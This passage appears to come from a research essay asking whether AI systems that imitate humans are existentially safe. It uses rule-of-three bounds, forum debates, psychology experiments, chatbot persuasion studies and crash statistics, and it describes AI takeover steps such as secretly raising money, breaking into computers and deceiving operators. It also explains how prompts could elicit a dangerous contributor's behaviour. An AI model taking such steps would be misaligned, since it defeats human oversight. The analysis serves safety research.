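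They also restrict the argument to programs that purely imitate. They contrast these with reinforcement learners and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like. They consider such planners a real extinction risk and want regulators to restrict them, without placing the same burden on imitators. The argument doesn't cover leading language models, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning.

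### Two denominators

No one has ever gained total control or caused human extinction, so the rule of three can give an upper limit on the probability of each. These limits depend greatly on which people are counted.

Demographers usually estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion people have ever been born. Rounding to 100 billion gives an upper limit on P(M) of three in 100 billion per life. The product can't exceed P(M), so the same limit applies to extinction by this route, even if everyone who took over the world would go on to destroy it.

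This limit is too low, because most of those people lived when nobody could have governed the other continents and so hardly count as trials. If only a tenth of them count, the limit is ten times higher. The risk allowed per life also adds up across a population. For the eight billion people alive today, 8 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁻¹¹ is 0.24, so the record does not exclude a chance of about one in five that somebody now alive will gain total control. This is not a forecast, but it shows that a tiny limit per life can still allow a substantial risk in a large population. The same calculation would apply to eight billion imitators, each doing a lifetime's work in ordinary human circumstances.

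For P(U | M), the relevant trials are people who have had total control over humanity. There have been none, so n is zero and the record sets no upper limit. The nearest substitute is people with the means to kill on an enormous scale, such as leaders with the authority to launch nuclear weapons. By a rough count, about 100 people, including 14 US presidents, have been the top political leader of a state while it had nuclear weapons. None of them has caused human extinction, which gives an upper limit of about 3% per leader.

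| Group | Approximate number | What none of them has done | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ever born | 100 billion | Gained total control over humanity | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per life |
| Leaders with nuclear launch authority | 100 | Caused extinction | 3% per leader |
| American and Soviet or Russian leaders since about 1960 | 20 | Caused extinction | 14% per leader |
| People with total control over humanity | 0 | Caused extinction | No limit |

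The 3% limit is shaky, partly because it counts leaders who had only a handful of bombs and could not have killed everyone. Only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have built arsenals of many thousands. Counting just their leaders since about 1960 leaves about 20 people and raises the upper limit to 14%. Harry Truman, the first of the hundred, did use nuclear weapons, in 1945, so for any use in war the record is one case in 100, with an upper limit of 4.7%. Neither count includes near misses. And nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so any record we have would show no extinctions.

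Nuclear leaders are also an imperfect comparison for someone with total control. They have usually had to fear retaliation, and they have depended on officers to carry out their orders. Someone with total control over a defenceless humanity would face neither obstacle, so the real P(U | M) could be higher than the leaders' record suggests. But a leader who is losing a war may have a motive to launch, while a person who already controls everything gains nothing obvious by killing everyone, so the real figure could also be far lower.

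The 3% limit is a billion times the 3 × 10⁻¹¹ limit. Which one applies to an imitator depends on whether it has to obtain its means as a human would.

### Unable or unwilling

Commenters disputed this point in April 2024, while the paper was still a draft. Grilo (2024) had posted extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum under the paper's title, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak. He wrote that no human has ever gained total control over humanity because no human has ever been able to, which leaves us with "zero data" on what a person would do with that ability. He thought that some people would certainly choose to subjugate everyone else.

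His objection also weakens the claim that a dangerous imitator would be easy to detect. Recognising a bad imitation requires comparing the program with a human in the same situation. Suppose one program would seize control if it had the chance and another would decline. Both might act exactly as humans do in ordinary situations, and there is no record of how humans act in the extraordinary situation where the programs would differ.

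Grilo answered that humans are also reluctant to seek such power, and a good imitator would be too. Extra resources matter less the more one already has, so a random person who received $10 million would have little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion, which he puts at 10% of global resources. People also usually gain power gradually, so a sudden leap would be out of character for an imitator. He added that there would probably be many imitators, each limiting what the others could do.

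Barnett accepted that an imitator would probably share the human sense of diminishing returns, and so would avoid very large risks. But he thought people gain power gradually because they can't do it faster, and that some would do it overnight if they could. He also disagreed about the $10 trillion, saying he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted it without the broad consent of others, assuming they could really obtain and spend it. Neither man had data, but if Barnett's figure is right, a faithful copy of a randomly chosen person has at least a one-in-ten chance of wanting a tenth of the world's resources, which is well short of total control but not the reluctance that Grilo describes.

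Grilo and Barnett were closer on extinction. Grilo pointed out that a ruler who endorsed it would be endorsing the deaths of his own family and friends, and that people often seek power in order to be praised, which requires other people to be alive. Barnett was also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want extinction, though he called that a relatively weak statement about a situation nobody has experienced. Geoffrey Miller, however, argued that imitation could easily become an extinction risk if the people imitated want humanity to die out. He believes many people do, and named radical environmental activists as an example.

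Developers can partly answer Miller by choosing whom to copy, as the 2019 proposal did with its cooperative household. But "very few" may still be too many if a program learns from the general population and runs in many copies. Suppose one person in a thousand would destroy humanity given the means. If developers gave such means separately to a thousand imitators, each copying an independently chosen person, the chance that at least one would use them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation applies to means that many parties could have at once, such as the ability to start a pandemic, but not to total control over humanity, which only one party can have at a time.

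Barnett also raised a possibility that the product leaves out. Even if nobody seizes control, he expects AIs to make up a growing share of the world over the long term, until humans are as vulnerable as hunter-gatherers beside industrial societies. Grilo replied that people born after 1960 also control a growing share of the world's resources without being a great risk to their elders.

### Power an imitator gains and power it receives

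Barnett himself expects imitators to be safe because they will not have godlike powers, and he suggested that the argument would have been stronger had it relied on this. The paper includes a version of the point in its reply about fiction, where the program can't write a working plan for conquest because no human could. This is the best part of the case for copying humans, and it works as long as an imitator has to gain its power by its own actions.

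A takeover by a program doing ordinary office work would take many steps, such as secretly raising money, breaking into other computers and deceiving its operators. Suppose that ten such steps are necessary, and that at each one, whatever has happened before, the person it copies has at most a one-in-ten chance of both choosing the step and succeeding. Her chance of completing all ten is then at most 10⁻¹⁰. As long as the accurate model of her stays in the cautious imitator's top set, the imitator can at most double the chance at each step, so its chance of completing all ten is at most 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Her lack of skill and her reluctance both lower these chances, so we don't need to tell them apart.

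The calculation fails if operators give the imitator the power themselves. An imitator that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person gets through 80 years of thought in under ten months, and a million copies can work on the same plan at once. Even if each keystroke is one that a human would make, no human could do what the copies do together. This also violates the fairness premise of the 2022 safety theorem. The singleton of 2019 depended on these same advantages of speed and number, so we can infer little about its safety from the fact that no human has taken over the world.

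For a program with that much power, the case depends almost entirely on P(U | M). Grilo gives good reasons to think that people would not deliberately kill everyone, and even his main critic agrees with that conclusion. But those reasons apply less to the word "allow" in Cohen and Hutter's phrase "cause or allow". A ruler with no wish to harm anyone could allow extinction by continuing a dangerous project that he had misjudged. Judgements about motive also don't provide a numerical estimate of P(U | M). A clean record alone would lower the upper limit on P(U | M) to one in a million only if about three million people had held such power without a disaster.

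## The case that humans are safe only in familiar conditions

People's record of behaving safely comes from the conditions in which they have lived. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in 2018 that this record might not hold if conditions changed, and that AI designers should therefore not start by assuming that humans are safe. He made the case in two posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, both listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page.

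Dai starts from known faults in machine learning. A system that works well on the kind of data it learned from can fail on anything else, a problem known as distributional shift. It can also fail on an adversarial example, an input that someone has searched for to make it fail. Dai sees no reason why human values and judgement should be free of such faults, and he calls the human versions "human safety problems". Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. The human counterpart is a person in a situation that nothing in her experience has prepared her for.

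Dai expects AI to put people in many such situations, even if it does what its users want. It might give them power faster than their moral development can keep up, or invent pleasures far more addictive than video games. It might sincerely try to help someone with a moral question and produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people's AIs might also manipulate someone on purpose. Dai thinks this kind of attack is easier than defence, because an attacker can easily check whether the target has changed her mind, while nobody knows how to define the line between manipulation and useful information.

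Dai wrote that he had once thought of human failures as rare bugs, but that the comparison with machine learning changed his mind. He came to suspect that humans behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, whose edges are hard to define, and behave badly outside it. If he is right, the operator at the imaginary plant may be very safe within that region. A faithful copy of her would be equally safe there, but would also reproduce her dangerous behaviour in other situations.

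Gaining power could take the demonstrator out of familiar conditions, even without strange arguments or inventions. Issawiki quotes an unnamed author's "pessimistic thought", from an online discussion, that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power. This friendliness often breaks down when someone gains a lot of power, so a program that faithfully imitated it would turn unfriendly as it became powerful. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai added the worry that many people's moral beliefs come from competition for status within their group. Such beliefs could quickly change for the worse if the group began to reward something else.

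He still considers ways for humans to guide AI. One of his proposals is an AI that ultimately answers to idealized humans, such as simulated people living in a familiar and supportive environment where nobody can manipulate them. They would meet new experiences only when they felt ready. In the meantime, the AI could learn from real people but stop relying on them if they became corrupted.

### Instinct and reflection as safeguards

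Dai had named moral and philosophical reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter called cousin_it countered that reflection is dangerous and that instinct protects us from it. A person might reason her way to a theory that killing a whole class of people would bring a golden age, with only her gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong to stop her.

Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved, and asked whether the player may shut it down, and whether it matters if she saves the game first or if identical creatures are alive in another copy. Instinct gives little guidance on these questions, and Dai pointed out that never shutting anything down isn't a safe default, because it could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere.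 He agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better.

He later suggested that instinct and reflection are best seen as checks on each other. Their failures aren't independent, since a person who wants something badly enough can find both an argument for it and a feeling that it is right. If each check failed once in a thousand cases, and the failures were independent, both would fail only once in a million. But if one case in 10,000 defeats both at once, the joint failure rate is about one in 10,000, however reliable each check is otherwise.

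Another participant trusted explicit reasoning more, because it has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai granted that people might reason their way to correct judgements, given enough time and friendly company. In the shorter run, he expected people to fall for some wrong arguments, and he offered Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting this weakness in others.

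### A claim that can be tested

Suppose the operator has made 876,000 decisions without a release, and one in 10,000 of them arose in unfamiliar conditions. By the rule of three, her overall release rate is below about 3.4 in a million. But only about 88 of the decisions arose in unfamiliar conditions, so the upper limit for those alone is about 3.4%. If the company installs a copy of her at a site where a tenth of all decisions arise in unfamiliar conditions, the upper limit on the copy's release rate is about 0.34%, a thousand times the operator's overall limit.

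The factor of a thousand is the increase in how often unfamiliar conditions arise, from one decision in 10,000 to one in ten. If the new site produces a kind of situation that never arose at the old one, the factor is infinite and the old record sets no limit on the risk there.

The argument so far is arithmetic, and someone who thinks humans are very safe could accept it. Dai's position also depends on an empirical claim, that the rate of harmful acts rises steeply when conditions change. Researchers can test this by comparing how often people do the same harmful thing under ordinary and altered conditions. Nobody can run the test with catastrophes, but psychologists have run versions of it with money, electric shocks and overdoses.

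### Power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders in a game with real money. A leader decided how much she and her followers would be paid, and could take more for herself by reducing the group's total. The experimenters varied how many followers and how many choices each leader had. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders took the selfish options more often when they had more of either. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

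That last result counts against solving the problem by choosing honest demonstrators, but the sums were small, taking more was within the rules of the game, and nobody was hurt. The finding that power had its strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone also needs independent confirmation, because interactions of this kind in samples of a few hundred often fail to replicate. In related research on feelings of power, a 2010 experiment with 42 people reported that holding an expansive posture raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 people and found neither effect.

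Power also doesn't affect everyone the same way. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that it made people more self-interested if being moral mattered little to their sense of self, but less self-interested if it mattered a lot.

Outside the laboratory, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used audits of Brazilian towns that the government had picked by lottery. Mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their final term. Only the towns were chosen at random, not the mayors who could run again, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a true experiment. Still, the result fits the idea that people behave better while they depend on others.

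Some people argue that total power would have the opposite effect. Every ruler so far has held power that was limited, contested and temporary, and has had reason to fear rivals. Someone whose position was completely secure would have nothing to be defensive about, and might become kinder over the years. The evidence from the Brazilian mayors doesn't settle this, because a mayor in a final term no longer faces re-election but still has to think about life after office.

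### Orders and emergencies

Milgram's obedience experiments are the best-known evidence that ordinary people will do serious harm under pressure. In the version published in 1963, an experimenter told each of 40 men to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the men, or 65%, went to the maximum of 450 volts. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the procedure had predicted, on average, that 1.2% would.

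In a later version of the experiment, Milgram let 40 participants choose the shock level themselves, and only one went to the maximum. That is a rate of 2.5%, and the rate under orders was 26 times as high. But one case in 40 gives an imprecise estimate. The true rate without orders could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.06% to 13%, so orders may have multiplied it by as little as five or as much as a thousand.

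Other researchers repeated the full procedure in the 1970s and also found high obedience. Mantell (1971) reported that 85% of participants in Munich went to the maximum of 450 volts, and Shanab and Yahya (1978) reported about 62% in Jordan. More recent replications have stopped early for ethical reasons. Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out, and found that 28 of 40 participants were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in a similar version of Milgram's experiment. Doliński and colleagues (2017) used only the ten lowest levels in Poland, and 72 of 80 participants went to the tenth. These two studies show that people still obey at the lower levels, but not how many would now go on to 450 volts.

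Some of Milgram's participants may also have doubted that the shocks were real. Perry and colleagues (2020) examined unpublished records and found that those who were convinced the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. And the experimenter had assured everyone that the shocks would cause no permanent damage. So 65% overestimates how many people would knowingly injure or kill a stranger on command.

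In a study by Hofling and colleagues (1966), an unknown doctor telephoned nurses at work and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug, which was in fact harmless. Twenty-one of 22 nurses were about to give it when an observer stopped them. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test with Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 prepared to give the overdose. The studies differed in several ways, so familiarity with the drug may not explain the whole drop. Still, a hospital that knew only the second result would have badly underestimated how many of its nurses would comply in the first situation.

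Emergencies change what people do even when nobody is pressuring them. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with three dangerous events, including a stall and an engine failure during take-off. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the events came as they always did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2017) also found, in a study of 20 pilots, that surprise made it harder to follow the procedure for recovering from a stall.

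The pilots were skilled and well-meaning, and they had practised for exactly these emergencies. The samples are too small to estimate how often a surprised pilot would crash. But an imitator trained on recordings of simulator drills would learn from pilots at their best and have little data on how the same pilots behave when surprised.

### Persuasion by chatbots

The newest evidence concerns the threat Dai had most in mind, machines that change what people believe. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against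 it, and the standard version had very similar effects.

In the same study, however, correcting the false claims in a further conversation reversed the new beliefs, so these participants could still respond to good evidence. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less able to mislead. The study measured belief rather than action, and believing more strongly in a conspiracy is very different from harming someone because of it.

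Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, using an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's view of reality, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorting views of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, value judgements in one in 2,100, and actions in one in 6,000. These are rates of potential harm, and the researchers usually couldn't tell what the user did afterwards.

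OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company then claimed 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot made them ill, because many people in a group that large would be psychotic or manic in any given week without it. Measuring the chatbot's effect would require a comparison group.

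A demonstrator who talks to chatbots all day may change after a company has checked that they are safe to imitate. The imitator will also receive messages from people trying to manipulate it. If it copies the operator faithfully, any argument that would have persuaded her to open the valve will also work on the copy, and an attacker can try thousands of arguments on it without anyone getting suspicious or tired.

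### From electric shocks to catastrophes

These studies all concern acts that many people will commit under the right conditions. It isn't obvious how their results apply to a catastrophic act, which might have a baseline rate of one in a billion.

If pressure multiplies every rate by the same factor, Milgram's factor of 26 would raise a rate of one in a billion to 26 in a billion. That is still very small, so the experiments would give little cause for alarm.

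Another way is to assume that people differ in how much it takes to make them do something terrible, that these differences follow a bell curve, and that pressure shifts the whole curve. Going from 2.5% to 65% requires a shift of about 2.35 standard deviations. If the same shift applies to an act with a baseline rate of one in a billion, the new rate is about one in 7,700, or 130,000 times higher.

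The same experiment is consistent with both answers. Studies of common misdeeds cannot show which is right, because the answers differ far out in the tail of the bell curve, where nobody has data. The curve may be quite wrong there. Some acts may be so repellent that no pressure moves people towards them, and nobody in authority is likely to order an operator to gas a town. People can more easily cause a catastrophe by mistake. An operator who would never harm the town on purpose could still do so by trusting a false instruction, as the nurses nearly harmed their patients.

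### One dangerous person in the pool

People discussing Dai's ideas have separated two worries about humans. One is that some individuals are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense. The other is that everybody might be, given enough power and a strange enough situation. The experiments above bear mostly on the second worry. The first arises even in familiar conditions, once developers train a program on many people.

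Suppose that 100,000 people contribute equal amounts of data and one of them would deliberately cause a disaster if he could. One might hope that the other 99,999 would make his influence negligible, particularly if the disaster takes ten steps. If each step independently had a probability of one in 100,000, the probability of all ten would be 10⁻⁵⁰.

At the start of a run, a faithful copy behaves as if it had picked one of the 100,000 contributors at random. It takes the first step of the ten-step plan with probability one in 100,000, because only one contributor would ever have taken that step. After that step, the best prediction of what comes next is whatever that contributor would do, so the copy carries on with the plan. The probability of all ten steps is therefore still about one in 100,000.

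The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed may not remove this risk, because the accurate model of the pool includes the dangerous man. The risk depends on his share of the data rather than his share of the people. If he writes ten times as much as each of the others, the rate is about one in 10,000.

A risk of one in 100,000 per run adds up quickly for software that runs many times. Developers could reduce it by screening contributors. A test that caught 90% of dangerous people and wrongly rejected 1% of harmless ones would cut the share of dangerous people to about one in a million. It would also turn away about 1,000 harmless people for every 100,000 applicants, which is a small loss.

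| Independent runs | Chance of at least one attempt, no screening | Chance of at least one attempt, after screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

Nobody has such a test, and it would be hard to validate one without many people known to be dangerous in this way. Developers could also require copies of two different people to agree before anything irreversible happens. If one person in 100,000 is dangerous, the chance that two people chosen independently are both dangerous is one in ten billion. Neither remedy helps with failures that nearly everyone shares. If unfamiliar conditions lead one ordinary person in 10,000 to cause a disaster, removing every malevolent person from the pool lowers the total risk by less than a tenth.

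The context of a conversation can also undo the dilution. If a certain kind of opening message is 1,000 times as common in the records of dangerous people as in everyone else's, such a message raises the probability that a faithful copy is continuing a dangerous person's record from one in 100,000 to about 1%. If the message is 100,000 times as common, the probability rises to about one half. A user who wants a dangerous person's help can therefore seek it by finding a message of this kind.

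### How rare such people are

The figure of one in 100,000 was an assumption, and the real share depends on the harm. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 for every 100,000 people. So deliberate killing is more common than one in 100,000 even within a single year, though most killers have a particular victim in mind and would not want to gas a town.

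People who kill strangers indiscriminately are a closer match. The Violence Project, a research centre with a database of public mass shootings in the United States, has recorded roughly 200 perpetrators since 1966. About 400 million people have been adults in the country in that time, so about one in two million has done this. The share who would do it must be higher, because the police stop some, and others die, lose their nerve or never get a weapon. Pilots who crash their aircraft on purpose show that such people also turn up in carefully screened professions.

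Even fewer people want everyone dead, and the evidence about them is thin. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to disappear, but only by people choosing not to have children, so a faithful copy of one of its members shouldn't hurt anybody. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader preached that the end of the world was near, is more worrying. Its members included trained chemists and doctors, and in 1995 the sect released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. It had also tried to make biological weapons. So at least one small group has had such aims but lacked the competence to achieve them.

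Surveys can't supply the missing number. Arceneaux and colleagues (2021) surveyed large samples in four countries about a "need for chaos", with items such as fantasizing about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity. They found that some people seem to enjoy the idea of destruction for its own sake. But agreeing with a survey item has no consequences, and some people answer carelessly or as a joke. When the Pew Research Center asked members of an online opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. A method with errors that large can't detect one person in 100,000, so it can't confirm either Geoffrey Miller's belief that many people want humanity to die out or Cohen and Hutter's belief that very few would accept it.

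### Evidence that would count against Dai

Dai's position would be hard to defend if people behaved about as well in strange conditions as in ordinary ones, and some evidence suggests they do. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in to help in about nine out of ten. Street fights are unfamiliar and frightening to most people, and earlier research had led psychologists to expect that bystanders would mostly look on.

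A stronger test would measure how often people commit the same harmful act as conditions become more unusual. If the rate stayed flat, or rose a little and then levelled off, people's behaviour in ordinary conditions would be a fair guide to their behaviour in extraordinary ones. If it kept rising as conditions became less familiar, Dai would be right that people are safe only in a small region of conditions. The test should include attempts by the most persuasive AI systems to talk people into harmful acts that those people believe are real, although the ethical limits that stopped Burger at 150 volts would apply here too. Large studies of people who suddenly gain power over others and no longer answer to anyone would also help. If these people behaved as they had before, that would weaken the claim that friendliness depends on a balance of power.

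To test the claim that people are safe only in familiar conditions, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as unfamiliar. Otherwise, whenever people behaved safely, anyone could defend the claim by saying the conditions must have been familiar, which would make it true by definition.

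## How often people cause disasters in high-stakes work

Road agencies, airlines, hospitals and data-centre companies have counted disasters for decades, and their figures are the best evidence of how often competent people cause disasters at work under ordinary conditions. But these figures all describe people whose equipment, procedures and colleagues catch many of their mistakes, so a program that copies only the person may cause disasters much more often.

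### Four kinds of work

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the official count of road deaths in the United States. Its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, down from 1.19 in 2024. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the agency's early estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02. NHTSA counts only deaths that occur within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit, also counts deaths from crashes on private property and deaths up to a year after the crash. NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the same six months, about 10% higher.

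These averages combine places and hours with very different crash rates. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the country's 50 most populous urban areas. Per mile, cars were involved in 7.5 times as many fatal crashes in Memphis as in Boston, and 6.2 times as many on weekend nights as in weekday daytimes.

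Airlines measure accident rates per flight instead of per mile, because much of the danger comes at take-off and landing. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reported seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights worldwide in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. With so few accidents, the 95% range for the underlying rate is wide, from about one in 14 million to one in 2.8 million. The count includes accidents that began with a mechanical fault or bad weather, so it overstates how often pilots cause fatal accidents.

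IATA's accident statistics leave out deliberate crashes. When the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 flew into a mountain in 2015 and killed all 150 people on board, IATA classed the crash as unlawful interference and did not count it as an accident. Between 1994 and 2024, official investigators in at least one country blamed a pilot's deliberate act for five airliner crashes, though two of those findings (SilkAir 185 and EgyptAir 990) remain in dispute. Many people suspect the same of Malaysia Airlines 370 and China Eastern 5735. Airlines flew very roughly 800 million flights in those years, so the rate is somewhere between one in 270 million flights, counting only the three undisputed cases, and one in 110 million, counting all seven.

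Surgeons occasionally operate on the wrong part of the body or leave a sponge or instrument inside the patient. Hempel and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies of both errors and found median estimates of 0.09 wrong-site operations and 1.32 retained items per 10,000 procedures. Both estimates are probably too low. Kwaan and colleagues (2006) found a similar rate of wrong-site surgery, about one in 113,000 operations, but they could count only cases that had reached a malpractice insurer. Retained sponges can go unnoticed for years. At the Mayo Clinic, where staff used X-rays to look for forgotten items, Cima and colleagues (2008) found one in about 5,500 operations, about 40% above Hempel's median.

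For computer systems, the usual figure is the share of failures that involve human action, not the rate at which people cause them. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, estimated in its outage reports of the early 2020s that human error contributes to between two-thirds and four-fifths of outages. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a running system. Neither figure measures how often an engineer's change causes an outage. If a company bought more reliable power supplies, the human share of its outages would rise even though its engineers were no more likely to cause one.

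| Work | Event | Recorded rate | Source and year of data or review | Chance per task | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, US | Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles | NHTSA, 2025 | 1 in 9 million per ten-mile trip | Private roads; deaths after 30 days |
| Airline flying | Fatal accident | 0.17 per million flights | IATA, 2024 | 1 in 5.8 million | Excludes deliberate acts; includes accidents that pilots did not cause |
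| Airline flying | Deliberate crash by a pilot | 4 to 9 per billion flights | Rough count, 1994–2024 | 1 in 110 million to 1 in 270 million | Disputed and unsolved cases |
| Surgery | Wrong-site operation | 0.09 per 10,000 | Hempel and colleagues, 2015 | 1 in 110,000 | Cases that nobody reported |
| Surgery | Retained item | 1.32 per 10,000 | Hempel and colleagues, 2015 | 1 in 7,600 | Items that nobody has found |
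| Running computer systems | Outage with a human cause | Two-thirds to four-fifths of outages | Uptime Institute, early 2020s | Cannot be converted | No count of exposure |

The "per task" column gives the chance that one job ends in the listed event. The events vary in severity, since most patients survive a retained sponge and an airline accident can kill hundreds. Driving and flying risks also convert fairly well to hourly rates. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is 3.3 deaths per ten million hours of driving. If the average flight takes two hours, airlines have about 0.9 fatal accidents per ten million hours of flying. An hourly rate would be misleading for wrong-site surgery, because the surgeon picks a side once per operation, however long it takes.

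The risk can also be expressed per decision, the unit used in several of the imitation theorems. A driver who makes one decision a second makes 1,200 on a ten-mile trip, so her average chance of causing a death is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision. The useful long-run bound for the cautious imitator requires her chance to be small in every situation, including the second after the car starts to skid, and even an average this small doesn't guarantee that.

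### Building a human driver to compare with Waymo

The most careful work on a human baseline concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software does not purely imitate human drivers, so its record doesn't test the theorems. But comparing Waymo with human drivers raises the same problems as comparing an imitator with its demonstrator, and road safety researchers have found ways to deal with many of them.

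The biggest difficulty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers is that their crashes are reported differently. Federal rules long required Waymo to report any physical contact, however slight, while human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Many drivers don't report even those crashes, in some cases to keep their insurance premiums down. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. A raw comparison would therefore include minor contact for Waymo but only more serious crashes for human drivers.

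Waymo's own researchers mostly compare automated and human driving on outcomes that are recorded fairly well for both, such as injuries and airbag deployments. They estimate the human rate from police reports and official mileage data. *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, sets out the basic method.

Comparing the crash rates of human drivers and a company's fleet requires using the same unit for both. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human rate must count vehicles too. Otherwise a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous.

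Researchers next match the roads that people and the taxis drive on. The benchmark on Waymo's safety page covers passenger vehicles in the counties where its taxis operate and excludes freeways, where people crash less often per mile. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since provided benchmarks for freeways. Within a county, a taxi fleet spends more of its time in busy districts than human drivers do. *Dynamic Benchmarks* describes how to adjust for this by weighting the human crash rate in each area by the fleet's share of miles there. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. They average three crashes per million miles. If a fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its human benchmark should be five.

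A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers also divide the police-reported rate for these crashes by 0.68 to include the missing ones. Waymo's published rate for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The researchers don't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

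In *Rise of the machines*, an independent IIHS comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced the driverless-car figures and left the human figures unadjusted. They started with 1,692 federal reports from all driverless-car companies, merged duplicates, and removed incidents that took place off public roads, weren't really crashes or happened with a human driving. That left 736 crashes. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name, and at least two of the three had to agree. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

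| Source and period | Event | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 (271.3 million miles) | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 (50 million miles) | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
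| | Injury crash worth reporting to police | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Teoh and colleagues pooled data from four cities, although Waymo's miles and human drivers' miles are distributed differently among them. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so the pooling hardly affects the result. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over the same distance, so the absence of fatal crashes is very little evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them.

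Both methods show that Waymo crashes much less often than people do, but their estimates of the human crash rate can differ by a factor of five. The groups behind them are both competent, and driving is one of the best-recorded kinds of work. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure falls to about 4.6. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of streets, since Waymo's figure is weighted towards the dense districts its taxis serve, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas.

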